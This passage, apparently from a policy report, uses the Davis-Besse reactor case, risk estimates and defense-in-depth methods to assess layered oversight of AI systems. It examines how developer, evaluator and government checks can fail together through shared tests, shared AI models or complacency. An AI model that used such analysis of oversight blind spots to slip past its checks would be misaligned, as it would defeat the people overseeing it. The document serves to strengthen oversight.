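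In mid-September the staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the five. The inspection rules did not require anyone to remove the insulation above the head, so inspectors had not seen all the nozzles. The staff therefore could not be sure of the plant's defense in depth, safety margins or monitoring. They also thought the risk estimate was close to an unacceptable level and highly uncertain.

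At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to change the agency's mind. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, lower the reactor's temperature by seven degrees Fahrenheit and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". Staff did think the dedicated operator would reduce the risk, but learned after the decision that this person would also have other duties.

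Brian Sheron, the manager who made the key decision, called a meeting on November 28. He asked the staff whether they could accept operation until February 16, and three objected. He then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to run until that date. Nobody did, and the NRC then dropped the order. Because the nozzles had not been inspected, staff could doubt that the plant was safe without being able to say that it was dangerous, so changing the question moved the burden of proof from the company to the staff.

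The agency's reasons are hard to reconstruct because it kept no record of the meeting and took a year to send FirstEnergy a written assessment. The table compares the staff's September findings with the explanation the NRC (2004) later gave GAO.

| Principle | Staff, September 2001 | NRC's later explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Met | Met, because inspections followed the engineering code |
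| Defense in depth | Not met | Met, because all three barriers against a release were intact and reliable |
| Safety margins | Not met | Met, because even the largest cracks seen at similar reactors left a considerable margin |
| Small increase in risk | Not met | Met, because the estimate was within the guideline |
| Monitoring | Not met | Not relevant to a decision that lasted six weeks |

GAO found no analysis from 2001 of how FirstEnergy's offer affected any of the principles. In briefings on November 29 and 30, after the meeting, staff still listed monitoring as unmet and now also doubted compliance.

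The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's financial losses had largely driven the decision. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found nothing in the records to settle it. The agency had also weakened its position by choosing an arbitrary deadline, December 31. Sheron told the consultants there was nothing magical about the date. The consultants argued that a date based on a risk analysis would have been much easier to defend, so in this respect the NRC had used numbers too little.

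### Where the estimate came from

The NRC multiplied two figures. It put the frequency with which a nozzle would break off and cause a serious leak at 2×10⁻² per year, or one in 50. It put the chance that such a leak would damage the core, because emergency cooling also failed, at 2.7×10⁻³, or one in 370:

2×10⁻² × 2.7×10⁻³ = 5.4×10⁻⁵ per year

The nozzles added about 5.4×10⁻⁵ per year, or one in 18,500, to the plant's calculated core damage frequency. The existing frequency was between 4×10⁻⁵ and 6.6×10⁻⁵ per year, so the nozzles roughly doubled the calculated risk.

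The NRC then converted the annual figure into a probability of 5×10⁻⁶, or one in 200,000, for the extra seven weeks. But December 31 to February 16 is about 0.13 years, and 5.4×10⁻⁵ × 0.13 is 7×10⁻⁶, or about one in 143,000. According to a footnote in the GAO report, the agency treated seven weeks as a tenth of a year, which gives 5.4×10⁻⁶, and then lowered the result to 5.0×10⁻⁶ to account for uncertainties. It should have stated a range instead of lowering the estimate. The difference was too small to affect the decision, but it shows how loosely the agency handled the figure.

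The figure of one in 50 was much less certain. FirstEnergy's estimate was 2.58×10⁻³ per year, about an eighth as high. The company assumed that earlier inspections had a 95% chance of finding a leak, and it left out the four nozzles at the center of the head because an engineering analysis had found them not susceptible to the dangerous kind of crack. FirstEnergy later found cracks through the wall of three of these nozzles. The NRC assumed the inspections were less reliable and got 3.4×10⁻². One of its analysts then reduced this to 2×10⁻² as a "best estimate", with little further explanation. The consultants interviewed about a dozen people involved in the case and heard the figure attributed to four different sources.

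With the same chance of core damage, FirstEnergy's frequency would give an annual increase of about 7×10⁻⁶, below the 10⁻⁵ limit, while the NRC's frequency gave an increase more than five times the limit. The result depended largely on how far the analyst trusted past inspections. The NRC never calculated a range. It told the consultants it believed its core damage results were accurate to within a factor of two or three, but gave no basis.

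### The hole in the vessel head

In March 2002 FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. Boric acid from leaking nozzles had dissolved the steel down to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which was not designed to hold the pressure. The lining had bulged and begun to crack. If it had broken, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and only the backup systems could have prevented a meltdown.

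The NRC's calculation had included a broken nozzle but not corrosion. Its staff believed that water leaking at about 600°F would flash into steam and leave dry crystals, which do little harm to steel. But as water evaporates, the acid in the remaining liquid becomes more concentrated and corrosive. Industry tests had shown that dripping acid could dissolve about four inches of steel a year. A technical report with relevant data had been available since 1998, but an NRC official said the agency had not considered it because the industry's research institute had not formally submitted it. The institute said the NRC charged a fee for submissions.

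Signs also appeared at the plant. Airborne rust and boric acid clogged filters, and workers removed fifteen five-gallon buckets of boric acid from the air coolers and their ducts. A plant engineer showed the NRC's resident inspector a photograph of rust streaks on the head, but the inspector did not understand its significance or pass it on. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Complaints from workers did not alert the agency either. It received 10 from Davis-Besse between 1997 and 2001, compared with an average of 31 at other plants.

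The company, the inspector and NRC headquarters were in effect three layers of oversight that failed from a common cause. All of them thought the deposits were harmless, and the NRC relied on the company for much of its information. The NRC objected that companies have a legal duty to give it complete, accurate information, and that its own task force had found FirstEnergy's answers inconsistent with other evidence. With accurate answers, the agency might have found the damage a few months sooner. That shifts some of the blame to FirstEnergy, but an oversight body will still miss problems if it can't detect wrong answers about them.

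The decision to wait seven weeks did not cause the damage, which had been developing for years. A structural study by the NRC (2004) estimated that the lining could have lasted another 2 to 13 months after the shutdown, with a median of five months. These figures are uncertain, partly because nobody knew whether the cavity was still growing. The NRC pointed out that a shutdown on December 31 would have revealed the same corrosion. GAO criticized the process that led to the decision, but did not necessarily dispute the decision itself, given what the NRC knew at the time.

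### One estimate on both sides of the limit

GAO said that the NRC had exceeded its own guideline, because 5.4×10⁻⁵ per year is well above 10⁻⁵. The NRC replied that this was only an intermediate step. Nobody had proposed to run the plant uninspected for a year, so the agency spread seven weeks of added risk over the whole year and assumed that it was zero for the rest:

| Reading of the estimate | Increase per year | Result under the guide |
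|---|---|---|
| Rate during the seven weeks | 5.4×10⁻⁵ | Generally refused |
| Averaged over one year, with the NRC's rounding | 5×10⁻⁶ | Considered, with further analysis |
| Averaged over one year, without the rounding | 7×10⁻⁶ | Considered, with further analysis |
| Averaged over ten years | 7×10⁻⁷ | Generally approved |

The last row illustrates the consultants' objection that an agency can make any temporary risk acceptable by averaging it over a long enough period. They compared the NRC to a driver who goes 100 miles per hour a tenth of the time, leaves the car in the garage the rest of the time, and claims an average speed of 10 miles per hour.

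The NRC was right that duration matters, since a plant that runs with a fault for seven weeks is less likely to have an accident than one that runs with the same fault for a year. But the guide's limits applied to changes to a plant's license, and GAO found nothing in NRC guidance that supported averaging. The consultants thought the agency should have compared the probability for the seven weeks with a limit on probability. One NRC guide had such a limit, 5×10⁻⁷, and the estimated probability was ten times higher. The NRC said this guide applied only to equipment taken out of service for short periods, although one of its officials had cited it as relevant.

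GAO found no evidence that anyone at the NRC had averaged the frequency in this way before February 2004, by which time the auditors had challenged the result. The 2002 assessment gave 5×10⁻⁶, but as a probability, not an annual frequency. This does not prove bad faith, and the consultants suspected confusion about the two measures. Still, an agency that chooses how to measure a risk after seeing the result can reach almost any verdict, even if its arithmetic is correct.

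A government that set a limit for AI oversight would need to avoid the same ambiguity. Suppose the three oversight bodies in the earlier example jointly miss 1.07% of dangerous cases and ten such cases arise each year. The chance of at least one joint miss is about 0.9% in an average month and about 10% in a year. The same oversight would meet a limit of 1% per month but fail a limit of 1% per year, so the government would have to choose the period before it saw the estimate.

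### Six chances in a thousand

In September 2004 the NRC (2004) published a preliminary estimate that the plant's chance of core damage in the year before the discovery had been 6 in 1,000, which is 1,200 times the 5×10⁻⁶ used for the decision. Since 1979 the agency had recorded only four events with higher risk estimates, one of them the accident at Three Mile Island.

The later figure covers a year instead of seven weeks, and it includes corrosion and two faults, unrelated to the nozzle decision, that FirstEnergy found after the shutdown. Debris could have blocked the system that recirculates cooling water after a leak, or damaged the high-pressure pumps. If we spread the later estimate evenly over the year, the seven weeks account for about 8 in 10,000, roughly 100 times the original estimate with its rounding corrected. This comparison is rough because the corrosion was probably getting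 worse and the later estimate still includes the other faults. When the analysts varied one major assumption at a time, the annual figure ranged from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100.

The NRC had earlier rated the three faults separately, and only the damaged head received the most serious rating. Together they posed a much higher risk than one would expect from the separate ratings, because the damaged head made a leak more likely while the other faults weakened the systems meant to handle a leak. Likewise, a government that grades each AI oversight body separately could overlook two moderate weaknesses that are dangerous together.

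### How much the number was to blame

PRA failed at Davis-Besse in the way the NRC had described in 1999. The analysts left out the most important threat, and analyzing the nozzle cracks more carefully would not have added it. Giving a range around the estimate would have been honest, but the range would probably have covered only uncertainty about the nozzles.

The risk analyst K. N. Fleming gives the most detailed defense of the method in the NRC report *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, written in 2003 for the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Fleming points out that deterministic studies had dismissed corrosion of the head since the 1980s, and that the PRA used the same assumption. He therefore considers the case a more serious embarrassment for deterministic safety analysis than for PRA. French regulators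 judged the same models too uncertain to rely on and required extensive inspections, a decision for which they needed no failure probability. French plants eventually replaced their vessel heads to avoid the cost of those inspections.

Fleming and GAO's consultants disagreed about what a better calculation would have shown. Fleming thought the risk of waiting a few weeks would probably have been small, though highly uncertain, even if the calculation had included corrosion. The consultants thought a proper analysis would have given "clear guidance for prompt shutdown". The NRC's later estimate, which Fleming did not have, supports the consultants' view, but it uses knowledge of the cavity that nobody had in 2001.

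The qualitative principles worked better in September. Staff did not suspect corrosion either, but they refused to assume the head was sound because nobody had properly inspected it. An important advantage of qualitative review is that a reviewer can object to missing evidence without first imagining what it might reveal. The principles worked less well once managers began to apply them. The guide set no consequence for failing one, and the NRC later declared defense in depth satisfied because all three barriers were intact, even though one of them was the corroded vessel. A 2003 report from an NRC regional office concluded with hindsight that the plant had violated all five principles.

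Officials also disagreed about how much the estimate had influenced them. Some said they had accepted the February date largely because of it, while another had ignored it. Sheron described it as a "calibration point" that would matter only if it were wildly extreme. The guide left managers free to decide how much weight to give the estimate and the qualitative principles, and they used that freedom to allow the delay. At a single meeting, they set aside three qualitative findings and an estimate above the guideline, so the number did not override the principles and cannot alone explain the decision.

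Writing down an estimate did help the auditors, because it gave them figures to check. They could trace the omission of corrosion, the unexplained reduction from 3.4×10⁻² to 2×10⁻², and the later averaging. They had much less to work with when they asked how the plant satisfied the other principles. A written qualitative review could have been just as easy to audit, but the NRC had not produced one.

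### The refusal to rate safety culture

GAO traced much of the failure to weak safety culture at Davis-Besse. Safety culture is the attitudes and habits that determine whether an organization puts safety first. FirstEnergy had restarted the plant with leaking equipment and cut short cleaning of the vessel head to stay on schedule. GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to assess safety culture, as regulators in Canada, Finland and the United Kingdom already did.

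The NRC refused, saying that such evaluations were subjective and that getting directly involved in a company's culture would amount to managing it. It preferred to infer the quality of management from inspection results and other indirect evidence. GAO replied that this evidence often came too late, and that the NRC could study patterns of behavior without telling companies how to organize themselves. In October 2003 NRC officials had themselves discussed possible indicators, such as how often a fault recurred and how quickly a plant fixed it, and the agency's advisers had recommended testing them.

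The objection to subjectivity was also inconsistent. The NRC had relied on a nozzle frequency that an analyst reduced by about 40% based on judgment. It had also made safety culture a condition of restarting Davis-Besse. In a November 2003 survey, about 17% of workers there said managers cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality problems. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in March 2004 but required an independent assessment of its safety culture every year for five years. The agency was willing to make this qualitative judgment after a near-accident, too late for it to serve as an early warning.

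The NRC later moved toward GAO's position. In 2006 it changed its oversight program so that inspectors would look for signs of weak safety culture in their findings, and plants with serious performance problems could face a separate assessment. In 2011 it issued a policy statement describing nine traits of a positive safety culture. The statement sets out what the agency expects but is not a binding regulation.

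In AI oversight, safety culture affects how reliable a layer is and whether it stays reliable. A government could look for the same kinds of evidence NRC officials discussed, such as how often an evaluator has to report the same weakness and how long the developer takes to correct it.

### Weaknesses that the rules had missed

We should weigh Davis-Besse against the cases in which calculated risks revealed weaknesses that deterministic rules had overlooked. The best known is the Reactor Safety Study's finding about small leaks. Fleming explains that the finding surprised people because engineers who thought in terms of defense in depth assumed that a severe accident would require several independent systems to fail, and so treated the risk of one as negligible. An assumption of independence can therefore go unnoticed in a qualitative argument as easily as in a calculation.

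In a later case, the Callaway plant in Missouri asked the NRC to approve a new way of repairing damaged steam generator tubes, which separate radioactive cooling water from the steam that drives the turbine. The repair met every licensing requirement, but those requirements covered only the accidents the plant was designed to withstand. NRC staff also considered what would happen if the core began to melt, and they found a problem that a compliance check would have missed. Very hot gas might rupture the repaired tubes and let radioactivity bypass the containment building. The staff calculated that the repair would increase the chance of a large early release enough to call for closer attention from management, and they were divided over whether to approve the repair.

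The NRC also used PRA in writing its requirements for station blackout, in which a plant loses its alternating-current power, and for reactors that fail to shut down when they should. It asked every plant to search for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used some form of PRA, but the NRC recognized that these studies were not good enough to support risk-based decisions in general. Fleming interviewed about 20 people, mostly NRC staff, and found wide agreement that risk-informed changes had improved safety while reducing unnecessary work. Their agreement is weaker evidence than a discovered fault, since many of them were judging their own program.

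The history of reactor shutdown systems shows why the calculation needed an outside check. In the early 1980s, analysts calculated that these systems were very unlikely to fail. In 1983 the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed, and improvements to such systems followed. GAO's consultants thought the NRC should have remembered this case when it considered Davis-Besse.

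Real incidents can also show how much the models leave out. After the Lewis group's report, the NRC set up a program to study near-accidents and estimate how close each had come to damaging a core. One person Fleming interviewed thought as many as 20% of the events studied involved initiating events or accident paths missing from existing PRAs. A government could measure the equivalent for AI oversight by checking how many real incidents followed paths that earlier assessments had left out.

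### PRA and defense in depth in later rules

The NRC has since strengthened both parts of the approach it used at Davis-Besse. The current version of the guide, *Regulatory Guide 1.174, Revision 3* (2018), keeps PRA as a basis for license changes and, according to the NRC (2018), adds guidance on defense in depth so that staff and companies interpret it consistently. A companion guide, *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, describes how to establish that a PRA is good enough to support a decision. It lets NRC reviewers skip an in-depth review of the basic model and concentrate on key assumptions and concerns raised by peer reviewers. This addresses part of GAO's complaint about quality, but it would have helped in 2001 only if a reviewer had questioned the belief that dry crystals were harmless.

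PRA began as an optional supplement for most existing plants, because the NRC could find no legal basis for requiring a full one. It has a larger role in the licensing of new reactors. The agency's rules, as revised in 2007, required applicants for approval of a standard design to describe a PRA and its results. In October 2024 the NRC proposed a new licensing framework, Part 53, that gave systematic risk analysis a central role. The proposal required defense in depth to compensate for uncertainties, which is the rationalist view. It also barred designers from relying exclusively on any single feature, human action or program, however robust, which is closer to the structuralist view.

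In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. It called for thresholds that would focus safety assessments on credible, realistic risks and, where feasible, be clearly fixed and supported by data. A threshold with a fixed averaging period would have prevented the dispute over the seven weeks. But in 2001 the NRC did not consider severe corrosion of the vessel head a realistic risk, so limiting the analysis to realistic risks would have excluded it again. The order also required the agency to reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. GAO's consultants had recommended the opposite after Davis-Besse, because they thought the NRC's staff should have asked the committee for help before deciding.

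## How qualitative criteria work and how they have performed

At Davis-Besse, managers could set aside the qualitative criteria partly because the NRC had never said what it took to meet them. The agency's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had warned about this gap two years earlier in *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999). The document combines a letter to the NRC's chairman with a paper by J. N. Sorensen, George Apostolakis, Thomas Kress and Dana Powers, which named and compared the structuralist and rationalist views. In the letter, the committee complained of "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" that had held up changes supported by risk calculations. The paper also identified the opposite danger, that risk calculations could undermine defense in depth.

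### Two reasons for requiring layers

A structuralist regulator asks what would happen if each barrier or safety feature in a design failed, and requires further protection against each of those outcomes. Some protections then become mandatory no matter how unlikely they are to be needed. The paper's examples are the containment building around a reactor and the plan for evacuating people who live nearby.

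A rationalist regulator starts with numerical targets, such as a maximum core damage frequency, and calculates whether the plant meets them. The regulator then looks for what the calculation may have left out or got wrong, and adds layers of defense to compensate. The committee conceded that, on this view, a plant could conceivably meet the target for large releases of radioactivity without a containment building.

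A structuralist government would require an outside evaluator for every powerful AI system, even if the developer's own safety team had an excellent record. A rationalist government would require one only if the estimated risk without an evaluator was too high or too uncertain.

Sorensen and colleagues proposed a compromise that applies the structuralist view at the top and the rationalist view below. At the top, the regulator sets separate goals for preventing core damage and for containing its effects, so that good prevention can't excuse weak containment. At lower levels, the regulator uses the risk calculation to decide what is necessary and prescribes extra layers only where the calculation is poor. The committee's letter gives fires as an example. To estimate how often a fire will damage the cables of several backup systems, analysts multiply recorded fire rates by largely subjective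 fractions, so the regulator should impose strict rules on fire prevention where such damage could occur. The models leave out smoke, so the regulator may also demand barriers against it.

How far down to extend the fixed requirements is a policy choice. The paper described the compromise as practical, but predicted that the rationalist view would provide the stronger foundation once risk models covered most of what mattered. By the same reasoning, a government would have to prescribe most layers of AI oversight for now, because nobody has a tested model of how oversight bodies fail.

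According to the NRC's *Certified Minutes of the ACRS/ACNW Joint Subcommittee Meeting* (2000), Powers later saw a possible paradox in the rationalist view, which uses an analysis to decide where to guard against that analysis being wrong. Davis-Besse soon became an example, because the risk model left out corrosion of the vessel head and so gave no reason to add protection against it. Apostolakis replied to the structuralists at the same meeting that treating defense in depth as a principle puts it beyond analysis. If regulators have to say which uncertainty a layer covers, they also have to examine how good the calculation is.

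### How a reviewer reaches a verdict

The single-failure criterion in US reactor regulations is a qualitative test. A safety system must still work after any one of its components fails, and several failures caused by one event count as a single failure. The reviewer assumes that each component in turn has failed and checks whether the system still works without it. The result is pass or fail, and the reviewer does not have to estimate probabilities.

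The criterion works well against random breakdowns, but a hidden defect can disable every copy of a component at once. Ferrante, Fleming and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancement of the Use of Defense-in-Depth and Safety Margin for Decision-Making Purposes*, note that common-cause failures, which the criterion does not cover, made some accidents, such as a total loss of alternating-current power, more important than designers had assumed. Software made the problem worse, because backup computers that run the same program have the same errors.

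*Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) gave NRC reviewers a way to look for shared failures. The reviewer divides the control equipment into blocks. A block, such as one computer, is the smallest part whose internal failures will not spread to other equipment. The reviewer then decides which blocks are alike, and assumes that all the blocks of one kind fail together and send out the most harmful signals they credibly could. The reviewer also assumes that every other block works perfectly but responds to those false signals. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, the reviewer checks whether the remaining equipment would keep radiation doses within limits, then repeats the process for the next kind of block.

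This method uses numbers for the consequences of a failure but not for its likelihood, because the blocks may fail together, and simply multiplying their individual failure probabilities would then be wrong.

The verdict depends on which blocks the reviewer treats as alike. Preckshot compares blocks on six kinds of diversity and ranks the differences within each kind by how much they help. The table's last column lists questions a reviewer might ask about AI oversight bodies.

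| Diversity of | Most effective difference | Least effective difference | Question about oversight bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analog and digital | Different arrangement of components | Does one body test a model's behavior while another studies its internal workings? |
| Equipment | Different makers with fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design | Do the bodies run their tests on different platforms? |
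| Function | Different physical mechanisms, such as gravity and pumps | Different response times | Can one body block a release and another withdraw a system afterward? |
| People | Different companies | Different testers or installers | Do the bodies have different managers, funders and staff? |
| Signals | Different quantities measured by different physical effects | A second set of similar sensors | Does one body read internal logs while another sees only outputs? |
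| Software | Different algorithms and logic | Different programming languages | Do the bodies use different AI models to run and grade tests? |

Some of the rankings are not obvious. For example, two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer rank above one design built by two manufacturers. By analogy, a government institute that used two unrelated methods could add more protection than a second evaluator that repeated the first evaluator's tests.

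No formula combines the six answers. Preckshot would readily accept an analog system as a diverse backup for a digital one. Two digital systems on different computers from different manufacturers would qualify if they also differed somewhat in their software, or in both their functions and signals. If one developer built both systems on similar equipment, they would probably need different software as well as different functions or signals. The reviewer has to document the reasons for each conclusion. A later NRC report offered a way to score diversity numerically, but the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that a score should not be the sole justification.

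Preckshot also warns against confusing diversity with quality. An organization with no experience of reactor protection would add diversity, but it might make basic mistakes that an experienced one would avoid. The same is true of a new AI evaluator with no ties to the existing ones.

### The three oversight bodies without a probability

Applying these tests requires some facts about the developer's safety team, the outside evaluator and the government institute. Suppose only the developer's team sees the model during training. The evaluator and the institute both run the same public tests on the finished model and rely on the developer's summary of problems found earlier. Only the institute can delay a release against the developer's wishes.

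The single-failure test reveals two weaknesses. If the developer's team misses a danger during training, no other body can catch it at that stage. If the institute fails after training, the evaluator may still find the danger but can't stop the release. So oversight depends on a single body at each stage, even though there are three in total.

The reviewer then looks for shared failures. If the evaluator and the institute use the same test set and it can't detect a certain danger, both will miss it, and only the developer's team is left to catch it. If the developer wrongly reports in its summary that training went smoothly, the evaluator and the institute can do their own work perfectly and still approve a dangerous model.

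A shared AI model can be harder to spot than a shared test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) considers software that AI models write, defend and test. The criteria in a leading standard for independent verification are that the checker be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two organizations could meet all three and still have the same blind spots because they use the same AI model. Ghanem also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that different models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable.

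Ghanem proposes measuring this dependence by dividing a checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws that someone else planted. A ratio of one indicates independence. If an evaluator missed 10% of planted flaws but 30% of the flaws in code written by the model it uses for checking, the ratio would be three. A government that tested the evaluator only with planted cases would then overestimate the protection it provides. Ghanem treats the idea that AI builders, defenders and testers fail together as a hypothesis, because no one has measured it across all three roles.

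The reviewer could recommend giving the institute access during training, giving a second body the power to delay a release, and having the bodies use different tests. These recommendations are specific and useful, but they don't show how much risk each change would remove or which to make first.

### Programs that failed together

Qualitative review assumes that visible differences between layers make them less likely to fail together. Researchers can test this well in software by running many versions of a program on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together.

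The best-known test is John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment, in which 27 programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A reviewer would probably have judged the programmers independent, since they were students at two universities who had no contact with one another while they worked. Each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and each program had to pass 200 trial cases before the main test. Knight and Leveson later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

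Eckhardt and Lee had already explained how this could happen. If b(x) and t(x) are the chances that two programs fail on input x, the chance that both fail on a random input is:

joint failure = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the same inputs are hard for both programs, even if their authors never met. In the earlier example of easy and hard AI cases, two bodies each miss 10% of cases overall. They would jointly miss 1% if their misses were independent, but they jointly miss 8.3% because the same cases are hard for both. The difference of 7.3 percentage points is the covariance.

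Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tested 69 combinations of five coding tools, 23 AI models and three programming languages, giving each combination one attempt at the original task. They then ran the 48 programs that passed the 200 trial cases on a million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but the researchers found 429 such inputs. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. The task required the smallest circle that encloses three points, but these programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

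Using different languages or coding tools did less to prevent shared failures than one might expect. In 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 65% of faulty pairs from the same coding tool and 55% of those from different tools.

Combining programs still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, took each group's majority answer, and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have done far better, averaging less than one failure per group. Over half of the single-program failures came from one bad program, which the other two members of its group could usually outvote. Voting did almost nothing to correct the shared mistake. The groups that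 still failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, roughly as many as a typical faulty program on its own.

This was a single task, with one attempt per combination. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 224 programming problems with twelve models. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct answers from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

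These results support part of the qualitative method. Preckshot had ranked programming language as the least effective kind of software diversity because modern languages had become so similar, and the results of both 2026 experiments match that ranking. But researchers had to measure joint failures to find that five programs would deliver less than half the benefit of independent ones, which a reviewer could not have known from the ranking.

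If two oversight bodies disagree about a dangerous AI system, someone has to decide between them, whereas the experiments used an automatic vote to settle disagreements between programs. For some dangers, a vote would be the wrong rule. If any one body could stop a release, a danger would get through only if all three missed it, but there would also be more false alarms.

### How an extra layer can reduce safety

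In the software experiments, adding a version could not make the others worse, but people may change their behavior when someone joins them. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in a 2004 article on nuclear security forces that adding guards can make a site less secure.

Several defenses can fail from a shared cause, such as a traitor among the guards who knows the defenses and may be able to disable more than one. Each new guard is another possible traitor. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being one, the chance that a force includes at least one is about 1% with ten guards and 9.5% with 100. Guards may also be less alert when they expect others to notice a problem. Sagan added that managers who feel well protected may take greater risks.

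The second effect does not have to be extreme to cancel the benefit of an extra body. Two independent AI oversight bodies that each miss 10% of dangers together miss 1%. If a third joins and all three become less careful, so that each misses 22%, together they miss 1.06%, slightly more than the original two. Giving another outside body access to unreleased models also adds people who could steal or leak them.

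Sagan shows that adding a layer can do harm, but not how often it does. An outside evaluator could also make a developer's safety team more careful, because the team knows its work will be checked. A reviewer should therefore ask what the existing bodies will stop doing when a new one arrives, and check again a year later. The single-failure criterion and the six kinds of diversity don't cover this effect, because having a backup doesn't change how pumps and computers work.

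### Defense in depth after Fukushima

The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 was a severe test of defense in depth. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. Two of the plant's six reactors each had an air-cooled generator that survived, but the water ruined the electrical equipment needed to deliver its power. The different cooling system did not help because these backups were still vulnerable to the same flood. At a third reactor, an air-cooled generator and its electrical equipment both survived and supplied enough power to help save two reactors.

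The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, concluded in a 2016 publication that defense in depth remained valid but that countries had to apply it better. In particular, they needed to make the layers more independent, protect them against natural hazards that could defeat several at once, and pay more attention to human and organizational factors.

Outside critics placed more of the blame on the people who had judged the layers sufficient. In 2012, a commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made. It blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, and found that they had failed to act on known risks from earthquakes and tsunamis. More written criteria would have helped only if someone outside that group had enforced them.

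Regulators also left out some layers because they were confident in the others. Before Fukushima, US rules on severe accidents aimed mostly to prevent them. Regulators assumed that defense in depth had already made such accidents so unlikely that the public needed little protection from their consequences. Sagan's point about managers who feel well protected applies to that assumption.

It is hard to test the agency's conclusion that the concept is sound but that countries applied it badly. Supporters can take an accident that stops short of disaster as proof that the layers worked, as the industry did after the Browns Ferry fire, and can blame a real disaster on poor execution. An accident can refute a specific claim, such as that flooding will not disable both sets of generators, but not the general advice to have several different layers. Reviewers who want to learn from failures therefore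 have to write down in advance which events each layer should survive.

### When there are enough layers

The most basic objection to qualitative criteria is that they give no reliable way to tell when to stop adding protections. Members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards admitted in a committee publication that this is true of both the structuralist and the rationalist views. Both depend on knowledgeable people discussing the risks until they agree. Robert Budnitz, a former NRC research director who had also served on the Lewis group, raised the problem at the January 2000 meeting, saying, "Without specificity, you don't know how to regulate." The NRC's draft rule for a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada required several barriers but set no goals for any of them, so applicants would have to show defense in depth without knowing how the agency would judge it.

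Thomas Murley, who had run the NRC's reactor regulation office, answered that in his experience defense in depth was a way to explain to Congress and the public, after the fact, how the NRC kept reactors safe, and was never a requirement. When his office decided whether to license the Shoreham plant in New York, it compared the plant with specific regulations, not with the general idea. Murley still thought the idea valuable as a guide because it directed attention to anything that could defeat several layers at once. After Chernobyl, it led him to see that a poor safety culture could do so. According to the NRC's *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History*, Robert Bernero, another former NRC official, similarly called defense in depth "not a formula for acceptability" and said that even a plant that had it might not have enough defense.

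Anyone who defends the idea this way can no longer claim that it can settle a decision. A government deciding whether to approve an AI release would still need specific rules, such as requiring two bodies with different test methods to examine every model before release.

Others tried to set a rule for when to stop adding layers, usually with numbers. One proposal in the NRC history would require containment buildings to fail in fewer than one in 100 severe core accidents. John Garrick, who co-chaired the 2000 meeting, suggested calculating the core damage frequency with and without each safety system to see how much it contributed. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted the NRC to set limits on both the estimated risk and its uncertainty, and to keep adding layers until a plant met both. All of these proposals need a model that represents the layers well enough, and the committee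 admitted that setting limits on the uncertainty would take considerable judgment.

A less numerical approach is to require more layers where the possible harm is greater and less well understood. At the meeting, Norman Eisenberg of the NRC gave the example of a smoke detector, which contains a little radioactive material but needs few layers, even if its performance is uncertain, because it can't do much harm. Powers opposed requiring defense in depth for most users of nuclear materials because they had plenty of operating experience and the worst outcome was usually limited. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) likewise describes diversity as protection against uncertainty, which engineers use more when they know less or when failure would be worse. This standard implies that the most capable AI systems need many layers, but it doesn't specify whether that means three oversight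 bodies or six.

### Cost, box-ticking and capture

Without probabilities, it is also hard to decide whether a layer is worth its cost. Sorensen and colleagues thought that the structuralist approach had served safety well but had sometimes imposed an excessive burden. Risk calculations had revealed gaps in the rules, as well as rules and equipment that contributed little to safety. Regulators were more willing to act on the gaps than on the superfluous rules. Ferrante and colleagues, two of whom worked for the industry's research institute or as a private consultant, agree that purely deterministic rules directed resources to areas with little safety benefit. The industry has a financial interest in this finding because it pays to comply with those rules, but it also had to pay to close the gaps that the calculations revealed.

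A qualitative reviewer can sometimes compare two reforms without numbers. If they cost the same and one fixes every weakness the other fixes and more, it is the better choice. But most choices are harder. The earlier comparison between a fourth oversight body and a reform of the existing three depended on whether shared causes accounted for more than about 2% of each body's misses, so a reviewer who refuses to estimate that share can't make that comparison.

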